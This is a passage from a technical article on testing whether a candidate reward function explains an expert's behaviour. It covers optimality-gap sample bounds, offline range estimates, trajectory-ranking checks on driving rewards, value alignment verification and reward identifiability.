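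These numbers are for the worst case, in which the expert's returns vary as much as possible. If the returns are steadier, the test needs far fewer trajectories. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the usual normal approximation gives about 80 for the same error and confidence. But the approximation can fail badly when the candidate reward has a rare, large penalty, such as one for accidents. If the expert has an accident in one trajectory in a thousand, a sample of 80 will probably contain none, and both its average and its standard deviation will be misleading.

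The formula also assumes that the auditor fixed the list of rewards before looking at the recordings. For a reward fitted to those same recordings, the auditor needs either fresh recordings or enough data to cover every possible reward at once, for which the paper's bound is

$$n \ge \frac{2SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With 100 states and 5 actions, the 3,506 trajectories become about 17.5 million, so fresh recordings are much the cheaper option.

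### The cost of exploration

How much exploration the auditor needs depends on how much structure the environment has. In a tabular environment, the auditor learns about each state and action separately. In a linear one, $d$ known features describe each state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features, so data from one state helps the auditor predict what will happen in others.

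| Setting | Exploration episodes, ignoring constants and some logarithms |
|---|---|
| Tabular, any rewards | $\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |
| Tabular, short list of rewards | $\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\,\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert\log\frac{\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert}{\delta}$ |
| Linear | $\frac{H^5d}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |

These formulas show how the number of episodes grows, but they don't give actual counts because they leave out the constants. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of episodes in the first row once $S$ is large, but only doubles it in the second. The reduction comes from skipping reward-free exploration. An auditor with only a few candidate rewards can explore once for each, with that reward known in advance, so the agent spends its time on the parts of the environment where the reward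 might be high. With 1,000 states and a failure probability of 0.05, this takes fewer episodes for lists of up to about 120 rewards, again ignoring constants.

The number of states doesn't appear in the third row, so the method can in principle handle very large or continuous environments. But the auditor has to know the right features in advance, and Lazzati and colleagues call the linear assumption strong. They proved in 2024 that no algorithm can improve on the first row by more than logarithmic factors when the list of rewards is long.

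### Why testing one reward is easier than finding them all

Earlier work tried to estimate the whole feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this can require a sample of the expert's behaviour from every state, even if the environment is linear and the auditor can ask what the expert would do in any state.

The proof uses a task with one step, many possible starting states and two actions. The only rewards allowed give $\theta$ for the first action and 0 for the second, with the same $\theta$ in every state. If the expert always takes the first action, the feasible set contains every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, a positive $\theta$ makes that choice a mistake and a negative $\theta$ makes all the other choices mistakes, so only $\theta = 0$ is left. An auditor who has checked all the states but one still can't tell whether the feasible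 set is an interval or a single point.

Testing one reward in the same task is much easier. If there are 1,000 equally likely starting states and the expert departs from the first action in one of them, the reward with $\theta = 1$ has a gap of only 0.001. The auditor can miss that state and still estimate the gap almost exactly. The feasible set is hard to learn because even a tiny departure from optimality excludes a reward completely, whereas each departure adds to the gap only the expected reward the expert loses by it.

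### When a trained agent stands in for the optimum

CATY-IRL's guarantees cover tabular and linear environments. In more complicated ones, such as a driving simulator with camera images, the obvious substitute is to train a reinforcement learning agent on the candidate reward and treat its return as the best possible. Comparing this return with the expert's is more informative when the agent scores higher, because a lower score may only mean that the agent was poorly trained.

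No policy can score above the best possible return. For any trained policy $\pi$, it follows that

$$\text{gap}(R) \ge J^{\pi}(R) - J^E(R)$$

where $J^{\pi}(R)$ is the agent's expected return under the candidate reward. If the agent reliably outscores the expert, the expert is not optimal under that reward, and the gap is at least as large as the agent's lead. It doesn't matter how the agent was trained or whether a better policy exists. Under the reward that ignores water, an agent that takes the short route scores 8 against the operator's 6, which proves that the gap is at least 2. To show that a reward fails at a threshold of $\Delta$, the agent has to beat the expert by more than $\Delta$.

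Both returns are averages over a limited number of episodes, so a lead for the agent could be due to chance. If the auditor trains 20 agents and picks the one with the highest score, part of that score is probably luck, so they should measure the winner again on new episodes. The agent and the expert also need to face the same starting conditions. If the agent trained in a simulator, its lead might come from a fault in the simulator, in which case it isn't evidence about the real environment.

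If the agent fails to outscore the expert, the auditor learns much less. The expert may be optimal, but the agent may also have trained too little, or settled on a mediocre policy and stopped exploring. If the agent's true return is below the expert's, the auditor at least knows that the training fell short, because the expert achieved a higher return. A tie is the hardest result to interpret, because the auditor can't tell whether a higher return is possible.

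The auditor can make a tie more convincing by starting the agent from a copy of the expert's behaviour, so that it only needs to find an improvement, or by repeating the training with different algorithms and random seeds. The auditor can also run the same training on a reward that the expert is known to do badly under. If the robot's agent can't find the short route even when water carries no penalty, its failure to beat the operator at $w = 3$ is very weak evidence that the operator's behaviour can't be improved on.

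None of this proves that a gap is small, because a proof requires an upper limit on what any policy could score. CATY-IRL computes such a limit when it explores for a short list of rewards and in linear environments. In these cases, its estimate of the best return is optimistic by design, meaning that with high probability it is at least the true value. In other environments, the auditor can sometimes get a limit by solving an easier version of the task. For the robot, every route has at least two steps, so no policy can score more than 8 whatever the water penalty. The operator scores 6, so the gap cannot exceed 2. For $w = 0$, the gap is exactly 2, because the trained agent's result already puts it at no less than 2. For $w = 3$, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 2.

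### When nobody can explore

Sometimes the auditor has only a fixed set of recordings and can't explore the environment. Lazzati and colleagues mention helicopter control, where exploration could wreck the helicopter, and driving, where it could hurt people. They prove with a small example that the gap may be impossible to estimate if the recordings leave out part of the environment.

An agent starts in a room and takes one of two actions. The first leads to room 1. The second leads to either room 1 or room 2, but the recordings don't show which, because nobody in them took it. The candidate reward gives 1 point for acting in the starting room, nothing in room 1 and 1 point in room 2. The expert always takes the first action and collects 1 point. If the second action leads to room 1, no policy could do better and the gap is 0. If it leads to room 2, another policy could collect 2 points and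 the gap is 1. The recordings look the same either way, however many there are, so any single number the auditor reports will be wrong by at least half a point in one of the two cases.

The remedy is to report a range, from the smallest to the largest gap the candidate reward could have in any environment that agrees with the recordings. In the example, the range is 0 to 1.

Suppose the delivery robot's auditor has only the operator's runs along the long route. The auditor knows the robot could have left by another door, but not where that door leads. In the best case for the candidate reward, the door leads nowhere useful, so the long route is optimal and the gap is 0. In the worst case, the door opens directly onto the goal. The robot would then lose 1 point for the step and gain 10, for a return of 9 and a gap of 3.

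| Wet-tile cost $w$ | True gap | Range from the operator's runs alone | After adding runs of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

The operator's runs alone can't distinguish the two rewards, which differ only in the penalty for a tile that never appears in those runs. Runs of the short route would distinguish them. These could come from any source, such as a clumsy trainee or an old version of the software, because they only need to show where the door leads.

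CATY-OFF-IRL, the offline version of the algorithm, calculates this range. It estimates the expert's return by averaging, as before. It calculates the best possible return twice, working backwards through the task each time. Where the data contain no example of an action, one calculation assumes that the action leads to the worst possible next state and the other assumes the best. The algorithm then compares each end of the range with the threshold and gives an answer for each. If the largest possible gap is below the threshold, the reward passes regardless of what the missing actions would lead to. If the smallest possible gap is above the threshold, the reward fails. If the threshold falls between the two, the result is undecided. At a threshold of 1, both of the robot's rewards are undecided until the auditor adds the extra runs.

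Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, had already applied this idea to exact optimality. Their algorithm PIRLO sorts rewards into those that almost certainly belong to the feasible set, those that almost certainly don't, and those that can't be classified from the data. They propose it as a "sanity checker" for rewards that other IRL algorithms produce, and illustrate it on highway driving data with an interpretable reward. PIRLO also accounts for sampling error in the parts of the environment that the data do cover. If an action led to the goal in 8 of 10 recorded attempts, PIRLO uses a range of probabilities around 80%, while a simpler algorithm in the same paper, IRLO, treats 80% as exact. Using a range makes a false pass or a false failure unlikely, but it requires more data.

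The amount of data an offline test needs depends on the rarest situations that the recorded behaviour can reach. If an action in a particular state turns up once in a thousand episodes, it takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. CATY-OFF-IRL must also keep track of which actions the data contain, which limits it to environments with a manageable number of states. Lazzati and colleagues left a version for large linear environments to future work.

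### Recordings of the expert alone

In many audits the expert's recordings are the only data. Lazzati and colleagues show that this limits which rewards are certain to be in the feasible set, a result they call "a bitter lesson". If the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, a reward is certain to be in the set only if, in every situation the expert reaches, the immediate reward for the expert's action is at least as high as for any alternative.

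For example, suppose the operator always charges the robot before a long delivery. The candidate reward subtracts 1 point for plugging in, subtracts nothing for setting off at once, and gives 10 points for the delivery. This reward seems sensible and may well be the operator's real one. But the recordings never show what happens when the robot sets off without charging. For all the auditor knows, it would end up exactly where it does after charging and score one point more. So the auditor can't be certain that the reward passes. A reward that gives 0 for copying the operator and −1 for anything else passes easily, although it contains nothing about deliveries or batteries.

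Any reward function under which the expert gives up some reward now for more later has this problem, and many real goals involve that trade-off. A threshold above zero helps a little, because it lets through reward functions that break the rule by a small amount. Data about the alternatives help more. Once the auditor knows where an untried action leads, and that the expert's action leads somewhere else, some reward functions that give the untried action a higher immediate reward can still be certain to pass. For the robot, a few recordings of it stranded in a corridor with a flat battery could be enough.

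## What can be checked by ranking a few trajectories?

In a complicated task, an auditor may be unable to work out the best possible return. An easier test doesn't require it. The auditor collects a handful of trajectories, asks people or experts to rank them, and adds up the candidate reward along each one. Ranking the trajectories by return should give the same order.

Suppose the auditor has one recording each of the delivery robot taking the long dry route, taking the short wet route, and standing still for 10 steps. The operator ranks them in that order, best first. Under the reward that ignores water, the returns are 6, 8 and −10, so the short route wrongly comes first. With a wet-tile penalty of 3, they are 6, 5 and −10, which matches the operator's order. The auditor only has to add up the rewards in each recording, and doesn't need to know where untried actions lead.

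### Why a wrong order counts for more than a right one

Knox and colleagues write the test as a rule for any two trajectories $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$:

$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

Here $\prec$ means that people like the first trajectory less, and $G$ is the return under the candidate reward. The rule covers every pair, so one exception shows that the reward does not rank trajectories as people do. More data cannot change this conclusion unless the people made a mistake or the recordings left out something they cared about.

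A reward can break the rule and still be good enough to train on. It may put two bad runs in the wrong order while giving its highest return to the right policy. In the diner example, the reward could reverse cake and soup without changing the muffin's gap. A wrong order is more serious when the expert's behaviour scores below an alternative from the same starting point. The difference in expected return is then a lower bound on the optimality gap, as it is when a trained agent outscores the expert.

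The comparison has to use average scores, because a single trajectory may score well by luck. If the commuter loses 5 points for changing trains, a day when she makes her connection scores −55, which is higher than the direct train's −60. But the route with a change averages −61 when days with missed connections are included, so the direct train is better on average.

A correct ranking proves much less. Each comparison rules out only the reward functions that order that pair wrongly. If we add 100 points per lift ride to the robot's reward with a wet-tile penalty of 3, the returns of the three recordings stay the same because none of them includes the lift, but the best policy is now to ride up and down all day. Ranking a thousand trajectories would still miss a fault like this in any place that none of them visited. The full optimality test would catch it because it searches over all policies.

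Ranking is stricter than the optimality test in one respect, though. In a task of fixed length, a constant reward passes the optimality test but gives every trajectory the same return, so it fails the ranking test if someone prefers one trajectory to another.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

This comparison is the second of the eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues applied to research on autonomous driving. The full list of faults to look for is:

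1. unsafe reward shaping, meaning extra rewards that hint at how to behave and may change which behaviour is best
2. a mismatch between people's order of preference and the reward's
3. the wrong tolerance for risk
4. loopholes that a trained policy can exploit
5. missing attributes, where the reward omits an outcome that matters
6. redundant attributes, where two parts of the reward measure the same outcome
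7. trial-and-error design, where designers adjust the reward until the trained agent behaves well
8. an incomplete description of the problem, such as a missing discount rate or time limit.

Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning that it needs a closer look.

Knox and colleagues studied 10 of the 19 publications in the review in depth. They had to write to the researchers for details, since only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount rate, time step and conditions for ending an episode. All eight research teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error.

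For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary trips: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. They assumed that anyone would choose the parked car over a certain crash. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards (collisions seemed impossible in the tenth task). Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

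One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 points if the car is completely out of its lane. For a 1 km trip that ends halfway in a crash at 60 km/h, the return is

$$500 \times 1 + 60 \times 0.05 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

The parked car gets 0 and a completed trip gets 1,003. The car that crashes misses the second half of its trip, but the damage itself lowers its score by no more than losing 0.02 millimetres of progress would. Knox and colleagues had to assume the trip length and speed, but the result hardly depends on them. Under the same formula, any crash more than 2 metres into the trip scores higher than staying parked.

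### The crash risk at which a reward is indifferent

The two remaining rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, with the crash last and the completed trip first. They could still allow far too many crashes for each completed trip. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

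Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

Isele and colleagues published one of the two rewards in 2018, for crossing road junctions. It gives 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A successful turn takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. A crash halfway through returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Turning and waiting therefore score the same on average when the fraction of turns that succeed is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, so a car that crashes on 16% of its turns scores better than one that waits. That car would complete about five turns for each crash and, with turns of roughly 20 metres, travel about 0.11 km per collision.

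Knox and colleagues compared such distances with estimates for American drivers, including drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. All nine rewards scored driving above staying parked even for a car that crashed as often as the drunk teenagers. Under the strictest reward, driving could still score better for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they did. The teenagers' crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate for all drivers of that age by 37. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. For the other eight, the error in the estimate would have to be enormous to change the result.

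The true reward should describe the task correctly throughout training. A designer might worry that a severe crash penalty would teach a beginner to stay parked instead of learning to drive. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues say training can start from a competent policy, or with a small penalty that grows to its proper size as the driving improves.

Comparing probabilistic mixes of trips can also reveal faults that don't show up when comparing single trips. Suppose a reward function scores each trip by the proportion of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

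Knox and colleagues suggest that their checks could also partly evaluate learned rewards. This takes more preparation than checking a written formula. They could work out a formula's return from an outline of a trip, but a neural network needs the actual states and actions as input. To score a crash, the auditor would have to simulate one, and the network's training data may not have included any crashes.

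### Scoring the amount of agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a score that they call the trajectory alignment coefficient. It applies Kendall's tau-b, an established measure of agreement between rankings, to the pairs that a person has compared:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward as in the person's ranking, and $Q$ is the number that have the opposite order. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

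The table's first two columns of numbers show their driving example. The third behaviour is a gamble, with nine safe trips for every crash, so its return under the first reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. For comparison, the last column shows a second reward that gives 11 points for staying parked.

| Behaviour | Person's rank | Return, first reward | Return, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 1 | 10 | 10 |
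| Staying parked | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| One crash in ten trips | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Certain crash | 4 | −50 | −50 |

The first reward ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Its one error is ranking the gamble above staying parked. The second reward also scores 0.67, but its one error is ranking staying parked above a safe trip. Training on the first reward could produce a dangerous car, while training on the second could produce one that never moves. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so an auditor should also look at which pairs are wrong.

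Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged, which avoids the scale problem that affects the optimality gap. Muslimani and colleagues also prove a result about potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Over an endless trajectory, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Two trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount and keep their order. If one starts at the charging dock and the other in the lobby, shaping can reverse their order, so the auditor should compare trajectories that start in the same place.

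The score depends on which trajectories the auditor picks. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set and obtained theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. More complex tasks may need more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether the coefficient could predict which racing agents a judge would prefer after training. It did clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. The judge was a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, so the number of preferences needed may differ for human judges.

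Some evidence suggests that the score helps designers. In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world, where an agent has to find food and water. When they saw only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the score, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They reported a lower mental workload, but the time they saved was not statistically significant. The "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure that the study used to judge the trained agents, so it was better information than a real expert would usually provide.

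Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a harder test with human judgements. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them saw the returns for each pair of trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), and the groups were so small that its size is very uncertain.

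The 2026 paper also turns the coefficient into an objective for training reward models. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the preferences contain no errors, then in the limit where only the order of the returns matters, a reward is optimal exactly when it reproduces every preference. All such rewards score equally well, however much they differ elsewhere. Reward models trained this way on one person's judgements of 148 pairs produced Lunar Lander agents that hit the target in 70% of runs, compared with 100% for agents trained on the simulator's own reward.

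When a benchmark comes with its own reward, researchers can rank trajectories by that reward instead of asking a person to rank them. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, did this for three simulated movement tasks, and their method's learned rewards scored between 0.60 and 0.72. If there are no ties, a score of 0.60 means that the learned reward and the benchmark's reward put 80% of trajectory pairs in the same order. These scores cover only the trajectories that came up during training.

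### How few questions are enough?

A few rankings can confirm a reward under stronger assumptions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) aim to design a test of whether an artificial agent's values are aligned with a human's, using as few questions as possible. They assume that the agent acts optimally under its own reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows.

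The tester wants to know whether every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward is also optimal under the human's. This requirement is stricter than the exact optimality test. If the wet-tile penalty is exactly 2, the delivery robot's two routes tie. The reward then passes the exact test, but a robot trained on it might take the short route. To rule this out, Brown and colleagues replace "at least as good" with "strictly better" wherever the human's reward makes one action better than another.

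Suppose that every run must end at the goal, and that the robot's reward has an unknown cost $c$ for each step and an unknown cost $w$ for the wet tile. The tester asks two questions:

- Is the long route better than the short one? A yes means that $w > 2c$.
- Is the long route better without a pause than with one? A yes means that $c > 0$.

Any reward that satisfies both conditions makes the long route without pauses the only optimal behaviour, so two correct answers are enough to verify the robot. Brown and colleagues found a similar two-question test for a grid world with land, water and a goal. The first question checks whether the agent would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the second checks whether it would rather cross land than water.

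Building a test in a driving simulator first required working out what the human wanted. A simulated person answered 100 questions about which of two trajectories was better, and the program removed redundant questions to make the test. One test had six questions and correctly classified every reward in the evaluation set. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

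The assumption about known features is essential. The robot that gets 100 points for riding the lift would answer both questions correctly, because neither route uses the lift. The tester would have to know that the lift might matter and include a question about it.

Asking an agent which trajectories it prefers is more conclusive than watching what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify an agent exactly if the tester knows nothing about how the agent chooses its actions. For example, an agent that makes a mistake in one of every 100 decisions on average has a 37% chance of making none in 100 independent observations.

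A tester who can build new environments can do better, provided that the agent is again optimal under its own reward. The tester first rescales the human's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. If a state is worth 0.6, the agent should turn down a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and accept one with a 65% chance. If it does both, its own rescaled reward for that state must be between 0.55 and 0.65. Two environments, one with the less attractive gambles and one with the more attractive, are enough to check the whole reward to any chosen precision, and the reward need not be a weighted sum of known features. But the tester has to see the agent's choice in nearly every state of both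 environments, or about 2,000 choices for a task with 1,000 states.

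## What does it show when a reward passes?

A pass shows only that no other behaviour scores much higher than the expert's under the candidate reward. It doesn't show that the reward describes the task. For example, a reward that gives 0 to everything passes the test for any expert, however unskilled, because every policy has a return of 0 and there is no gap between the best possible return and the expert's.

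Rewards that do describe something can also both pass and still lead to different best choices. The delivery robot's operator always takes the long dry route, which is optimal for any wet-tile penalty $w$ of 2 or more. Suppose a second building has the same wet route, with 2 steps and 1 wet tile, but a dry route of 8 steps. The wet route returns $8 - w$ there and the dry route returns 2, so the robot should go through the water if $w$ is 3 and around it if $w$ is 10. Recordings of the operator's choices in the first building can't show which value is right. Near misses have the same problem. In the muffin example, two rewards had the same gap of 0.01, but the best choice was cake under one and soup under the other.

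### How much freedom one expert leaves

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) derives exactly which rewards fit an expert that maximises return plus an entropy bonus. This case is favourable for the auditor because such an expert eventually tries every action, and the frequencies of its actions show how much better one is than another.

Even so, many rewards fit the expert's policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $k-1$ independent probabilities for each state, because the probabilities in a state add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain undetermined. In a task with 100 states and 5 actions, an auditor who knows the expert's policy perfectly has 400 of the 500 numbers needed to determine the reward.

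The missing numbers are the values of the states. Pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward makes the expert's policy $\pi$ the best one and also gives the states those values:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the temperature and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. An action can be attractive because its immediate reward is high or because it leads to a good state, and we can't tell these reasons apart from the expert's choice.

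### Potential shaping

Some of this freedom is harmless. For example, potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each step's reward, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state.

To see why this never changes the optimal policy, add up the extra terms along a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_n$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

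The agent receives $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when it arrives at each intermediate state $s_t$ and loses the same amount when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term for the last state tends to 0. If the task ends, $\Phi$ is 0 in the final state by definition. In both cases the return falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does.

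The same argument works from any state $s$, so shaping lowers the value of every action there by $\Phi(s)$. The best action therefore stays the best, and the differences in value between actions don't change, so a noisy expert of either kind chooses each action as often as before. The optimality gap is also unchanged, because the best return and the expert's return both fall by the average of $\Phi(s_0)$. None of these steps used the transition probabilities, so shaping is harmless in every environment with the same discount rate.

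Suppose that $\Phi$ is 5 on the robot's wet tile and 0 everywhere else, with $w = 3$ and no discounting. The robot now earns 5 points more than before for stepping onto the wet tile, but loses them on the next step, so the short route still returns 5 in total. The extra 5 points look like a serious mistake only when that first step is read on its own. A bonus of 5 points for stepping onto the tile, without the later loss, would raise the short route's total to 10 and make it the best route.

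The condition on final states matters. If a run could also end at the charging dock and $\Phi$ were 5 there, the robot would never lose those 5 points, and it might go to the dock instead of making its delivery.

### Differences that matter in another environment

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. They find that, given unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, demonstrations from any of the three standard kinds of expert are enough to compute an optimal policy in the expert's environment. The ambiguity can do harm when someone uses the reward in a different environment.

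A wrong reward can pass when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose a second commuter cares only about minutes and chooses the route with a change, which takes 50 minutes on four days in five and 80 on the fifth, when she misses her connection. Its average reward is −56, which is better than −60 for the direct train. Another reward gives −60 when she makes the connection and −40 when she misses it. Its average is also −56, so it passes too, although it is higher when she misses the connection. Then a new timetable makes her miss the connection half the time. The route with a change now averages −65 under her real reward, so she should take the direct train, but it averages −50 under the other reward, so by that reward she should keep changing.

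Skalse and colleagues call this kind of difference "$S'$-redistribution", since it moves reward between the possible next states $s'$ while keeping the average the same. They prove that if an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, then for any chosen value, there is a reward that matches the true one on average throughout the first environment and gives the action that value on average in the second. The error in the second environment can therefore be arbitrarily large.

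This result depends on rewards that vary with the next state. A reward that depends only on the state and action leaves nothing to redistribute, but shaping can then be harmful. Suppose a door leads to the wet tile 80% of the time, and $\Phi$ is again 5 on that tile. The reward for using the door must include the average bonus of 4. In a building where the same door always leads to the wet tile, the robot still gets 4 points for using the door but loses 5 when it leaves the tile.

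More reward functions fit an exactly optimal expert than a noisy one. The test can't detect a change to the reward that keeps the same set of best actions in each state, which is why $w$ could be 3 or 10. In states that the expert never visits, almost any reward passes as long as it doesn't make going there worthwhile. For example, a penalty of 100 for riding the lift passes in a building where the operator never needs the lift, but it would stop the robot from going to a goal on another floor in a different building.

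| How two rewards differ | Same best actions where the expert worked? | Same best actions if transition probabilities change? |
|---|---|---|
| One is a positive multiple of the other | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping, same discount rate | Yes | Yes, if the reward can depend on the next state |
| Outcomes of an action have different rewards but the same average | Yes | Not always |
| Penalty for something an optimal expert avoids is larger in one | Yes, if both are large enough | Not always |
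| Different rewards in places an optimal expert never visits | Yes, if neither makes a visit worthwhile | Not always |

### Testing a reward on its own training data

A pass is even weaker evidence if the candidate reward came from IRL on the same demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer describe IRL as looking for a reward that reproduces the demonstrations when an agent maximises it. Such a reward was chosen because it passes the test, so passing again on the same demonstrations confirms that the fitting program worked but adds no evidence that the reward is right.

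The formula from Cao and colleagues shows that a reward can pass even if it only reflects how often the expert took each action. If we set every $v(s)$ to 0, the reward becomes $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Suppose an operator takes the long route on 73.1% of runs and the temperature is 1. The reward is then log 0.731, or −0.313, for the long route and log 0.269, or −1.313, for the short route. The entropy version of the gap is exactly zero. The same method gives a gap of zero for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally, including the child with the joystick.

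A pass on the training data means more when the fit could have failed. If the only adjustable number in the robot's reward is the penalty for each step, no positive penalty can explain the longer route, and that failure would show that the reward lacks something. Adding the wet-tile penalty makes the reward fit, which is some evidence that water matters to the operator, though any other feature that separates the two routes would have worked too.

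### Fresh recordings, bad behaviour and margins

One remedy is to fit the reward to some of the demonstrations and test it on the rest. This catches a reward that has fitted accidents in the training demonstrations, such as a pause one operator made once. The auditor has to use the held-out demonstrations sparingly, because adjusting the reward after each failure gradually turns them into training data.

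The result also depends on which recordings the auditor holds out. If all the recordings come from one building, a random split puts the same choice between two routes in both halves, and every $w$ above 2 passes on both. Holding out a whole building is a much harder test. In the second building described above, an operator whose real penalty is 3 walks through the water, and that behaviour has a gap of 4 under $w = 10$.

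The all-zero reward passes on any recording, so fresh recordings of good behaviour can't expose it. To catch it, the auditor needs bad behaviour that should fail under the reward being tested, and has to check that this behaviour's gap is large. The auditor can do this with the range test that Lazzati and colleagues designed for imperfect experts, by entering the bad behaviour as an "expert" who loses at least $L$ points.

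The table compares four candidate rewards, assuming that the operator's real penalty is 3. The copying reward gives 0 for repeating the operator's recorded action in the first building and −1 for any other action in the same state. It gives 0 for everything in the second building, where there are no recordings to copy. The bad behaviour is standing still for 10 steps.

| Candidate reward | Operator's gap, first building | Gap for standing still, first building | Operator's gap, second building | Gap for standing still, second building |
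|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $w = 10$ | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| $w = 3$ | 0 | 16 | 0 | 15 |

All four rewards pass when tested on the operator's behaviour in the first building. Testing them on a robot that stands still there exposes the all-zero reward, but the copying reward still passes because it gives standing still a low score, though for the wrong reason. The copying reward also passes on the operator's runs in the second building, where it scores all behaviour equally, so only bad behaviour in that building exposes it. The auditor can also learn more from subtler mistakes than from standing still, since any reward that penalises each step gives a low score to a robot that does nothing. For example, a run with a needless detour around a dry patch tests whether the reward penalises water or merely favours long routes.

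Another remedy is to require the expert to beat the alternatives by a margin. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which every alternative ties with the expert. Ng and Russell's rule for choosing between rewards rests on the same idea. But a margin can also rule out the correct reward. The long route beats the short one by 1 point under $w = 3$ and by 8 points under $w = 10$, so a required margin of 2 would reject the operator's real reward and keep the wrong one. A correct reward would also fail if the expert didn't care which of two corridors the robot used. The auditor also has to set a fixed scale for the reward, as in the ordinary test. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count maximum-margin IRL among the heuristics that select one reward from the feasible set without a guarantee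 that it is the true one.

### Experts in several environments

Testing in different buildings can expose a bad candidate and also narrow the range of possible penalties. If the operator is exactly optimal, each choice between a wet and a dry route gives an upper or lower limit on the penalty $w$. In the first building, the dry route takes 2 extra steps and the operator uses it, so $w$ is at least 2. In the second, the dry route takes 6 extra steps and the operator takes the wet route, so $w$ is at most 6. A third building where the dry route takes 4 extra steps would halve the remaining range.

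With noisy experts, two environments are often enough. Cao and colleagues consider two experts who share a reward and a temperature but differ in their discount rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, or in their transition probabilities $T_1$ and $T_2$. They ask whether any functions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of the state can satisfy

$$u_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,u_1(s') = u_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,u_2(s')$$

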